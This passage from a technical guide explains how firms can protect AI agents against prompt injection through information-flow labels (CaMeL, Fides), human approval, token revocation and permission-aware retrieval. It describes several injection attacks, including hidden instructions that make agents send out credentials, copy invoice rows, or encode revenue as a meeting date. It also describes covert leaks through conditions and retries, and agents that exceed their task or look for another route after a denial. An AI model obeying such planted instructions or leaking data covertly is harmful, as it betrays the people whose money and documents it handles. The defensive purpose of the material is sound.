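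The policy would also block a genuine invoice, because the label depends on where the number came from, not on whether it is correct. A better plan would take the account number from the supplier's record and the amount from the purchasing system, both of which the firm trusts. It would need only the order number from the email.

The order number is untrusted too, so the firm needs a rule for accepting it. Endorsement means treating untrusted data as trusted under stated conditions. If the supplier has eight open orders, the firm could limit the quarantined model to choosing one of them. The firm could then endorse the choice, because the worst a fraudulent email could do is make it pay one of the supplier's real orders at the wrong time. A choice among eight options carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, too little to hold an instruction or a bank account number.

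Declassification, the equivalent for confidentiality, allows more people to read a piece of data. The finance team's payment schedule is private, but the reply tool has to send a supplier the date when the firm will pay its invoice. The firm could declassify that date for that supplier only and keep the rest of the schedule private.

CaMeL checks these policies when the plan reaches each tool call, so it may do a lot of work before a forbidden step stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, can verify, for instance, that the agent always looks up an order before making a payment. If the plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT gives the privileged model an example of the violation to help it write a new plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

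### Fides: deciding along the way

An agent can't plan some tasks until it has read something. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting.

Fides lets the main model choose its steps as it goes, but hides untrusted tool results from it. When a mail tool returns emails, Fides stores them in variables and gives the model only the variables' names, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents. It can also use a quarantined model to check whether the emails contain a meeting request, and restrict the answer to true or false.

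The main model then reads that true-or-false answer and decides what to do next. If there is a request, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without reading it. Reading the answer technically exposes the main model to untrusted data, but one bit can't contain an instruction. Fides includes the data's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted true-or-false answer while rejecting untrusted free text.

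A policy can also set different rules for different arguments. For example, a messaging policy might require a trusted recipient but allow message text based on a web search. This is more useful than banning every untrusted argument, but the message could still be misleading.

### Security and completed tasks

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. The table combines their results for both models and compares them with Costa and colleagues' GPT-4o results for Fides and an ordinary agent. The completion rates for Fides and the ordinary agent are averages over AgentDojo's four settings.

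| System | Successful attacks, label checks off | Successful attacks, label checks on | Tasks completed without attacks, checks off | Tasks completed without attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| Fides | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |
| CaMeL, banking only | 5 of 622 runs | 0 of 588 runs | 69% | 38% |

Costa and colleagues report that Fides completes 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent, but both agents had label checks on in that comparison. If a firm replaced an unprotected agent with Fides, task completion would fall from 84% to 50%. Stronger models narrow the gap. With checks on, Fides completed 68% of travel tasks using OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 41% using GPT-4o.

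A better model can't help when the policy forbids what the task requires. When its checks were on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking runs with each of the newer models, which suggests that the policies limited how many it could complete. Several AgentDojo tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on its contents, and a strict policy blocks this whether or not the file is malicious.

CaMeL's design stopped nearly all the attacks even with its label checks off. Garby and colleagues explain that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests need a tool call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. The other 47 include attacks that change a value in an otherwise correct plan, which are a better test of the labels.

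Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, Randori, which always checks labels but can endorse data in its plan. It completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Two of 1,296 attacks across three models succeeded, and both depended on endorsement. Without endorsement, however, task completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5.

Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo's strongest standard attack without adapting it to Fides. Rewording an email can't change its label, so adapting an attack should help less against systems that rely on labels than against a trained model or a filter. An attacker who knew the firm's setup would probably look for a mislabelled source or a careless endorsement rule instead.

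### What the guarantees assume

Information-flow control depends on correct labels and sound release rules, as Zhou and Zhang note in their survey. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would arrive. The invented firm would not have that knowledge and would have to decide for itself whether to trust a supplier's portal, a shared folder or a document that an attacker may have placed in the index.

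It can also be hard to establish who can read a piece of data. Costa and colleagues inferred who could read an email from its sender and recipients, but someone may have shared it more widely. They also assume that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Their approach, like ToolFence, therefore treats any text the clerk copies from a supplier's email into a request as the clerk's own words.

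The software also has to track every route that data can take. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter could lose a value's untrusted label when a plan inserted that value into a longer piece of text. It could also miss information that leaks through a condition. Suppose a plan sends a message only if a colleague's salary is above £60,000. The message doesn't contain the salary, but its arrival reveals that the salary is above that amount. CaMeL blocks this simple version. If the condition instead changes a variable and the plan sends the message later, CaMeL labels the variable only if the plan changes it. Otherwise, the variable stays public even though its value depends on the salary.

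One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but CaMeL can retry a failed plan, and its tracking doesn't cover the retry loop. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰ (1,048,576) values, enough to identify most salaries to the nearest pound. Garby and colleagues address these gaps with a new programming language for agents. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that the language's interpreter tracks labels through every program, including code that a model writes during a task. The proof does not show that the labels on incoming data are correct.

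Fides deliberately allows some leaks through an agent's choices, so an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls may learn something from the sequence. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would require blocking almost every outward call once the agent has read anything confidential.

Untrusted data can also influence which part of an approved plan runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, calls this branch steering. If the accounts agent plans to hold a payment when the supplier reports a delay and pay otherwise, the supplier's email determines which happens. Each branch may be acceptable, but the supplier can still choose the one that benefits it.

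### False facts without instructions

An email can mislead an agent without giving it instructions. A supplier might claim by email to have delivered goods that are still in its warehouse, and an accurate summary would repeat the claim. Fides can prevent the summary from going to the wrong person or triggering a payment directly, but the clerk may read the summary and approve the payment. The quarantined model can also produce a bad summary. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email could make it return an empty one.

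In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent made the attacker's payment by following the user's instruction. CaMeL's developers had found the same kind of attack in their own tests and said that CaMeL is not meant to prevent it. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack, but it could no longer pay genuine bills from files either.

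An agent can make a bad decision even when it relies only on trusted data. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The amount was trusted, so Fides correctly allowed the change, even though the agent had little reason to make it.

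The same can happen with the £840 invoice. If the stationery never arrived but order 1187 is still open, the supplier can send an ordinary invoice with the right order number. The account number and amount come from trusted records, so the order passes the endorsement rule and the payment passes the payment rule. To stop the payment, the firm needs a delivery record or someone who knows whether the stationery came.

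## Requiring human approval, stopping an agent and withdrawing its access

Human approval is most useful when a person knows something that the firm's records don't contain. For example, a payment for stationery that never arrived can pass every automatic check, but a colleague who knows that it never arrived could refuse the payment. Human approval works badly as a check on everything an agent does, because people who get many requests tend to stop reading them carefully.

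### Which actions need a person

OpenAI advises firms to treat changes to live systems, movement of sensitive data and significant financial or external actions as boundaries. Each boundary should have an enforced limit, a required approval and a recovery path. The invented firm could sort its accounts agent's actions by asking five questions in order:

1. Should this action ever happen? If not, a rule should deny it, because asking a person only creates a chance of approving it by mistake.
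2. Can the firm undo it quickly? If so, as with saving a draft, it can run without approval.
3. If not, how much could the firm lose? An action needs approval if it could cost more than the firm is willing to lose to one mistake.
4. Does it open or move sensitive data? Approval has to come before the agent reads the data, since blocking a later email doesn't undo the read.
5. Does it affect anyone outside the firm? It needs approval unless a rule already controls the recipient and the content.

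| Proposed action | Main consideration | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Open a purchase order | The clerk may read it, and it isn't sensitive | Run |
| Pay £840 for an open order, to the account on file | Hard to undo, but the payment rule controls the payee and amount | Run |
| Pay £1,290 for an order of £1,200 | Nobody ordered the extra £90 | Ask the finance manager |
| Email a supplier a summary of its contract | The firm can't recall the email, and no rule covers its wording | Ask the finance manager |
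| Change a supplier's bank details | This would defeat the payment rule's account check | Deny |

The approver may need more options than approving or rejecting an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes systems in which people review a plan before the agent starts, edit a proposed action or redirect the agent partway through. For example, if an agent proposes paying a £1,290 invoice, the manager could reduce the payment to £1,200 and query the delivery charge.

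### What the approver must see

A request that names only the payments tool gives the manager nothing to judge. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination. For the £1,290 payment, the request could look like this:

```
Pay          £1,290.00
To           the supplier's account on file, ending 4471
For          order 1203, which has £1,200.00 left to pay
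Why ask      £90.00 more than the order
Amount from  the supplier's email, 09:12 today
To undo      the supplier would have to agree to a refund
Task         "Pay this morning's invoices if they match the orders"
```

Ordinary software should fill in these fields from the tool call and the firm's records. If the model wrote the summary, an injected instruction could make a harmful payment look routine. The approval should cover only the values shown, so that any later change to the amount or account needs a new approval.

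A reviewer sometimes can't tell from an action's details whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead it to copy full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

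Hossain and colleagues tested how much information reviewers need. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
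| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from the combined statement could be due to chance, because the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The statement also depends on software to identify the connection between steps. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

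Approval prompts in real products often don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that script to run.

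### How carefully do people review requests?

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users evidently read the plans, though they may reject some simply because they dislike them.

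Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands when asked to approve them. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic published the comparison when it made the automated check the default.

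The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did much better than Anthropic's testers, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest description. But half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Anthropic's test is closer to everyday work, so firms should probably expect results nearer to Anthropic's when prompts are frequent.

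A long run of approvals is also weak evidence that an agent should be given more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

### The workload

Suppose the invented firm's agent handles 15 invoices a day and makes about 13 tool calls for each. If every call needed approval, the finance manager would get about 200 requests a day. Reviewing them would take about 100 minutes at 30 seconds each, or more than two hours at 39 seconds, the median time for reviewers with a full log.

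Suppose also that two of those requests are harmful and that the manager catches 90% of harmful requests. If the catches are independent, the chance of missing at least one is:

1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or 19%

At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the chance of missing at least one of the two requests is 98%. The catches may not be independent, since the same misleading details in both requests could fool the manager twice. If a manager with a 90% catch rate always caught both or neither, the chance of any miss would fall from 19% to 10%, but the chance of missing both would rise from 1% to 10%.

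Requiring human approval for every action can be less safe than requiring it for only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. The fewest dangerous actions got through when the system sent 64% to 72% of actions for review. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so those percentages don't apply to real people, but the drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports the assumption.

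If the firm asked the manager only about exceptions, there might be ten requests a day, which would take 20 minutes at two minutes each.

### Reducing the number of requests

A sandbox reduces approval requests by letting an agent work freely inside fixed limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84% fewer requests in internal use. The sandbox has to restrict both file and network access, because a manipulated agent could use an open network to send out any secret it can read, or use open file access to escape the sandbox and reach the network. The payment rule similarly lets the accounts agent make routine payments while limiting the possible loss.

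A second model can review actions that fall outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted a person. The reviewing model approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases, so it had to stop and ask a person only three times.

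These reviewers also make mistakes. In tests with synthetic cases, OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went too far in pursuit of the user's goal, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its check missed 17% of 52 such actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic doesn't recommend the check as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The invented firm has only ten exceptions a day, so it has little reason to replace the manager.

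A single approval can also cover several calls. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. The manager could give one approval, valid until 5 p.m., for a list of 12 invoices that states each payee and amount. A thirteenth invoice or a changed amount would need a new approval. Without such limits, a reusable approval can permit almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", and such commands can run arbitrary code.

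General rules written in advance may not help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group had to allow or deny every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

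The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on each action separately. People had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the other group. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the rules group. Still, the result suggests that a rule protects people mainly when it settles the decision without asking them, as the firm's ban on changing bank details does.

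### Choosing the approver

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing approvers who understand the work and don't benefit from approving it, and rotating them between tasks to prevent fatigue. In the invented firm, a clerk who wants to clear a backlog of invoices shouldn't approve the exceptions. A question about whether goods arrived should go to whoever receives deliveries.

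Requiring a second person's approval also helps when someone has deceived the first. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher sent an employee a ready-made prompt that concealed an instruction to steal login credentials. The employee gave it to Claude Code, which sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 runs. Asking that employee for approval might not have helped, because they believed the task was genuine. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have reliably stopped the theft.

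The firm can measure the manager's attention by occasionally inserting a fake harmful request that the payment system will not carry out. A real request that nobody answers should expire without running. The firm also needs to plan for what an agent does after a refusal, since *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a denial. Claude Code's automated mode calls in a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

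### Stopping an agent doesn't revoke its access

Stopping an agent ends the process that makes tool calls, while revoking its access cancels the credentials the process uses. OpenAI treats these as separate operations. A service may still hold a valid token after the task ends, and work already under way can continue after a credential is revoked.

Suppose the accounts agent submits a payment of £840 at 10:00 and gets no reply. The payment may have gone through, or the request may never have arrived. At 10:01 the finance manager stops the agent and revokes its access. This prevents a retry, but Zhou and Zhang point out that it doesn't cancel the submitted request or show what happened to it.

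Someone has to look up the payment in the payment system, using its identifier. If it went through, the firm records the money as spent. If it is still in a queue, the firm can ask the payment system to cancel it. If the system confirms that it has no such payment and will not accept a late copy, a person can pay the invoice. Until the firm knows the outcome, the £840 should keep counting towards the daily limit.

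The agent may also have a token for the document service that lasts an hour. If that token was ten minutes old when the agent stopped, a sub-agent or thief with a copy could use it for another 50 minutes. Disabling the credential broker would prevent new tokens but leave this one valid. The firm has to revoke it at the authorization server and confirm that the document service now refuses it, because a service that checks tokens offline may still accept it. In Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, each session has its own token, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's login.

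Withdrawing access is harder when several people share an agent. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records delegations as a graph and can cancel one link at a time. If the clerk and the finance manager both use the same search agent, cancelling the clerk's delegation leaves the manager's intact.

Stopping an agent or revoking its access can't recall data it has already sent. If the agent emailed a rival's prices to a supplier, the firm can warn the rival and ask the supplier to delete the message, but it can't make the supplier forget the prices. It can change any password the email contained. The firm also has to delete or restrict the use of any passages in the agent's stored results.

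### How quickly can organisations stop an AI system?

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related roles for its *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026). More than half (56%) did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought it would take no more than 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer. Only 36% said that people approve most AI actions before they happen.

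The European results were similar. According to ISACA's *New ISACA research reveals AI blind spot at the heart of enterprise risk* (2026), 59% of 681 respondents did not know, and 21% thought they could do it within half an hour.

An auditor who doesn't know the answer may work with an engineer who does, so these figures don't show that 56% of organisations would be slow. The respondents were also estimating, and "AI system" covers far more than agents. The full poll's question about preparation was more useful. Only 12% of respondents said that their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly (ISACA, 2026). ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* reports that another 39% did not know whether a documented process exists.

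### A response drill

A firm can replace such estimates with measurements by running a drill. OpenAI divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. It recommends practising with a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving agents broad autonomy. The firm should decide in advance who responds, how they stop the agent and what must happen before it can restart.

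In the invented firm's drill, a colleague copies the agent's document token and runs a script that opens harmless test files, while a test payment gets no reply. Timing starts when the script opens its first file.

| Stage | What the responders do | When the clock stops | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | End the agent's task and any sub-agents | The agent makes its last tool call | 15 minutes |
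| Contain | Revoke tokens and disable the affected tool | The services refuse every old token | 50 minutes |
| Recover | Trace the payment and repair any records | Every action has a known outcome | 4½ hours |
| Learn | Fix the weakness and repeat the attack | The repeated attack fails | 6 days |

The firm should also record how long detection took. Here, nobody noticed the script for 12 minutes. The responders then stopped the agent within three minutes but forgot to revoke its document token, which worked until it expired. At 20 reads a minute, the script could open 1,000 files, 700 of them after the agent had stopped. Revoking the token when they stopped the agent would have prevented those 700 reads.

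A faster response would do less to protect the firm's money, because an agent can reach its £20,000 daily limit in seconds. To limit the loss of documents, the firm could have software automatically suspend a token after an unusual number of reads. OpenAI advises restricting automatic responses to narrow, preapproved actions like this and leaving serious or ambiguous incidents to human responders.

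## Enforcing document permissions in retrieval

A valid token lets the accounts agent use the search index, but it doesn't determine which of the 50,000 documents a search may return. The index contains copies of the documents, usually without the permissions set on the originals.

### How copying loses permissions

The firm's indexing software runs under an account that can open every document. The document system checks that account's permissions when the software copies the text into the index, but it does not check later searches of the index. Unless the firm arranges otherwise, the index does not record that only the directors could open a particular board paper. Early releases of several vector databases also had no authentication, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

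To keep the permissions, the software has to copy each document's ACL to every chunk it cuts from that document:

```
chunk      contract 0418, part 3 of 12
text       "Payment is due 30 days after delivery..."
embedding  [0.021, -0.117, ...]
readers    finance group, purchasing group
ACL read   09:00 today
```

The label should list groups, not their members. When the clerk searches, the search service queries the identity provider for the clerk's current groups. If the clerk leaves the finance group at noon, the next search uses the new membership and no label has to change. If the labels listed everyone in finance by name, the software would have to edit every chunk that finance may read.

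Changes to a document's own ACL still have to reach the index. At 12 chunks per document, the invented firm has 600,000 chunks. If each chunk stores a copy of its document's ACL, a new rule on a folder of 2,000 contracts means updating 24,000 chunks. The firm could cut that to 2,000 updates by keeping one ACL record per document and having each chunk point to it. The software should apply changes as the document system reports them, and compare all the labels with the originals every night to catch any it missed.

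If a chunk has no permission label, the retrieval system should withhold it from all users. In tests reported in *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), filtering by permission blocked unauthorized documents as long as the labels were complete. When 12.5% of the labels were missing and the system let unlabelled documents through, models again copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases.

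A retrieval system that copies document permissions accurately also copies any errors in them. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues point out in *Position*, a September 2025 paper from Microsoft, that ACLs themselves can contain mistakes, which someone has to find and fix. If a manager once accidentally shared a salary folder with all staff, perhaps nobody noticed because nobody browsed there, but a search about pay would find it at once.

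### Where to check

A firm can give each group its own index, filter a shared index before the search, filter the results afterwards, or check the user's access to each result in the document system.

| Method | Leakage | Speed and storage | Recall | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | None between groups, if each document goes into the right indexes | Fast searches, but many duplicate chunks | Full | Until the software updates every affected index |
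| Filter before search | Forbidden chunks never become candidates, if the labels are right | One copy, but some indexes handle filters slowly | Full, if the index copes well with filters | As old as the labels |
| Filter after search | Forbidden chunks reach the search software, though not the model | One copy, and fast unless the search has to be wider | Can lose most of the permitted results | As old as the labels |
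| Live check at the source | Catches access withdrawn since the last update | One extra request per document | Can't restore a result that the search missed | Almost none for withdrawn access |

Recall here means the share of relevant, permitted passages that the search finds.

Separate indexes are simple for a few groups that share few documents, but they need much more storage when people share many. If each of the firm's 400 employees had a personal index of 5,000 documents, the firm would store chunks for 2 million document copies, 40 times the original collection. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) describes VEDA, a system that reduces this duplication by splitting a collection into blocks of documents that exactly the same roles may read. VEDA copies blocks into other indexes until it reaches a storage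 limit, then merges blocks. It ran 2.24 to 5.60 times as fast as SIEVE, an earlier system with several indexes.

Many vector databases avoid comparing a query with every chunk by linking each embedding to its near neighbours and following the links towards the query. If a filter applied before the search hides 90% of the embeddings, few links may be left to follow. Some databases add extra links to compensate. The clerk's 5,000 documents make only 60,000 chunks, though, so the software could compare the query with all of them. With 768 numbers per embedding, that takes about 46 million multiplications, which an ordinary server can do in well under a second. Han and colleagues also found that a plain scan beats a linked index when the group of documents is small.

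### What filtering afterwards costs

The clerk may read 10% of the documents. If the search takes the ten best matches from the whole index and then removes the forbidden ones, the clerk keeps, on average:

10 × 0.1 = 1 result

The chance that all ten are forbidden is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35%

About one search in three returns nothing, even if the index holds many useful passages that the clerk may read. A task grant that limits the agent to 1,500 documents, or 3% of the index, raises the chance of an empty result to 74%.

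This calculation assumes that permission is independent of relevance, which is rarely true. The clerk mostly asks about invoices and is allowed to read most of them. If the clerk could read 60% of the passages near a typical question, a top-ten search would come back empty about once in 10,000 times. For a question about pay, the closest passages are mostly salary records, and the filter could remove everything ranked above the staff pay policy that the clerk was looking for. The ten best chunks may also come from one document, in which case the filter keeps or removes them all.

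The usual remedy is to fetch more chunks than needed. Han and colleagues define an inflation factor, the number of items in the index divided by the number the user is allowed to read, rounded up. For the clerk it is 50,000 ÷ 5,000 = 10, so a search that needs ten chunks should fetch 100. On average, ten of those will be permitted, and the chance that none are falls to about 1 in 38,000. The extra work grows with the inflation factor, so filtering after the search suits users who are allowed to read most of the index.

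Filtering after retrieval can work well if the system fetches enough items. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Sibo Liu, 2026) tested this approach on an agent's memory of past conversations. The system fetched 20 items, dropped the forbidden ones and kept up to five. It found 97.2% of the relevant permitted evidence, the same as filtering first. However, the tests included at most eight distracting facts about other people, so these could not fill the 20 places. A permission filter can also improve answers as well as protect documents. With no filter, recall was only 67.4%, because facts about other people took up places that permitted facts should have had.

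In that test, the late filter let no forbidden items reach the model. Yet Liu and colleagues cite a study by Namboothiri in which checking permissions after retrieval exposed unauthorized content in 86.1% of basic queries. The two results probably measure different things. A late filter always lets forbidden chunks into the search software, where a re-ranking model, a log or a cache may copy them before the filter removes them. An engineer who filters late has to place the filter before all of these components.

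### Stale permissions

If the index updates its labels every four hours, the clerk can lose access to a contract just after the noon update and still find it in searches until 4 p.m. When access changes at a random time, the delay averages two hours.

A live check closes most of that gap. Before any chunk enters the prompt, the search service checks with the document system that the clerk may open the document now. Ten checks at ten milliseconds each would add a tenth of a second, or less if they run at the same time. Google's Zanzibar usually responds within ten milliseconds, but an ordinary document system may be slower or may limit the number of requests. If the document system doesn't respond, the search service should drop the result.

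The live check doesn't help with access that someone has just granted. The old label excludes the document before the check runs, so the clerk has to wait for the next update, but nothing leaks.

The invented firm should use both labels and live checks. The labels would narrow the search to the clerk's 5,000 documents, and a live check would then confirm that the clerk may still read the ten chunks the search returns. Checking all 50,000 documents live for every query would be far too slow, and with labels alone the clerk could keep reading documents for up to four hours after losing access to them.

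### Can a model be the only gate?

Keeping ACLs accurate is tedious. An alternative is to describe each role in a sentence and let a model decide what fits it, as *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) does. One filter judges the user's question and another judges the answer, both using a description of the user's role.

The test data were 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, where wizards, clerics and other characters may each use only certain spells. Of 389 questions, the system should have blocked 261 and allowed 128. The best of four small models made the right decision 85% of the time. Its precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.91 imply that it let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden questions and refused about 35 of the 128 permitted ones.

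A simple filter that matched the role against each spell's label scored 91% with the same model writing the answers. Some of its mistakes came from searches that missed the right spell, and others came from the model using its own knowledge of a well-known game. With a private contract, neither kind of mistake would be a failure to enforce the label.

If the filter misses 9% of forbidden questions and the attempts are independent, someone who tries eight has a 53% chance of getting at least one past it.

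Newer models are better at judging what they may access. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) includes 12 tasks in which an agent has to confirm that it may read something before reading it. Without guidance, GPT 6.2 Astra read too early 13.9% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon 36.1%. Adding a checklist, which takes little effort, reduced GPT 6.2 Astra's rate to zero. But 12 tasks are too few to rule out a rare failure, and the wording of a request can still influence a model.

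*Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues that models should not decide who may receive a document. In its design, the assistant can reach the documents only through a gate that applies a policy set by an accountable person. The gate never reads the text of the request, so the wording cannot affect its decision. ARBITER's figures support this arrangement. As with payments, a model could still serve as an extra check that refuses requests the ACL allows.

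### Summaries, caches and memory

A document filter works only when there is a search. The content can reach people by other routes once the agent has read it.

Caches are probably the easiest to overlook. Suppose the finance manager asks what the firm agreed with the stationery supplier, and the answer draws on a board paper. The software stores the answer under the wording of the question. When the clerk asks the same question an hour later, the software returns the stored answer without searching, so it never checks whether the clerk may open the board paper. The firm can prevent this by storing a list of source documents with each answer and reusing the answer only for someone who may open all of them. In *SoK*, a review of 72 papers, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) warn of the same risk from logs and conversation histories.

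In Sibo Liu's design, as in Fides, a reader can see a summary only if they have access to every source. The software can also write a separate summary for each audience. If any source is unknown, it doesn't create the summary.

For conversation memory, the design labels each fact with the people present when someone said it. Before each call to the model, the software checks who is in the conversation and includes only facts that all of them may see. For example, a fact from a group chat that included Bob can be used in a private chat with Bob, but a fact Alice shared privately can't. In 10,000 simulated histories, memory without these labels put forbidden facts into 82% of prompts. With the labels, none of 200,000 prompts contained a forbidden fact.

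Keeping every conversation separate also prevented leaks, but recall fell to 74.0%, compared with 97.2% for the labelled memory. The labels depend on correctly identifying who is present. If the software matches an email address to the wrong person, it will apply the rule to the wrong audience.

### Graph links

Some retrieval systems build a graph of people, companies and projects from the documents, and follow its links to find related material. Suppose a clerk is allowed to open an invoice that names the stationery supplier, and the graph links that supplier to a board paper about replacing it, which the clerk is not allowed to read. A filter that checks only the first result would approve the invoice and let the search continue to the board paper.

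*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Retrieval Pivot, a system that checks authorization at every hop. Links need permission labels too, because the existence of a link can itself be confidential. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that graph systems leak less raw text than ordinary retrieval but more information about entities and relationships. A firm should restrict each link to people who can read the document it came from. Otherwise, a clerk could learn from a link that the board is discussing a particular supplier without opening the document.

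### Everyone in the conversation

Bhatt and colleagues show why checking the permissions of the person asking may not be enough. In their example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message telling her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds the figure, which she is allowed to read, and suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice approves the ordinary-looking email, and Bob learns that the revenue is $7 million.

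No filter that searches the reply for confidential text would be likely to catch this, and nor would Alice. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose a participant-aware rule, under which a document may enter the prompt only if everyone involved in the interaction may read it. If *R*(*p*) is the set of documents that person *p* may open, the agent may use:

*R*(*p*₁) ∩ *R*(*p*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*p*ₙ)

The assistant retrieves only documents that everyone who will see its output has permission to read. For an email, that means every recipient, including anyone copied in. For a shared document, it means everyone who can read that document. For example, if Bob can't read the revenue report, the assistant never retrieves it for a reply to him, whatever his email contains.

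The rule can remove most of an assistant's usefulness. If the clerk shares a chat with a colleague in purchasing who may read 6,000 documents, and the clerk may read only 1,200 of those, the agent can search only the 1,200. If a supplier joins the chat, the agent can probably search none of them, so it can no longer look up when the firm will pay.

Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception if the owner of the information explicitly consents. An agent that sends messages without review has to leave the document out. Consent has the weaknesses of any approval, but a request for consent is easier to judge than the draft was. Alice could answer whether her assistant should use the revenue report in a reply to Bob, even though she couldn't detect revenue information in a meeting date. The firm could avoid repeated requests about routine facts by releasing them in advance, as it does with the payment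 date it declassifies for one supplier.

When someone joins a shared chat late, the earlier messages may contain material from documents that the newcomer can't open, so the software should hide those messages or start a new chat.

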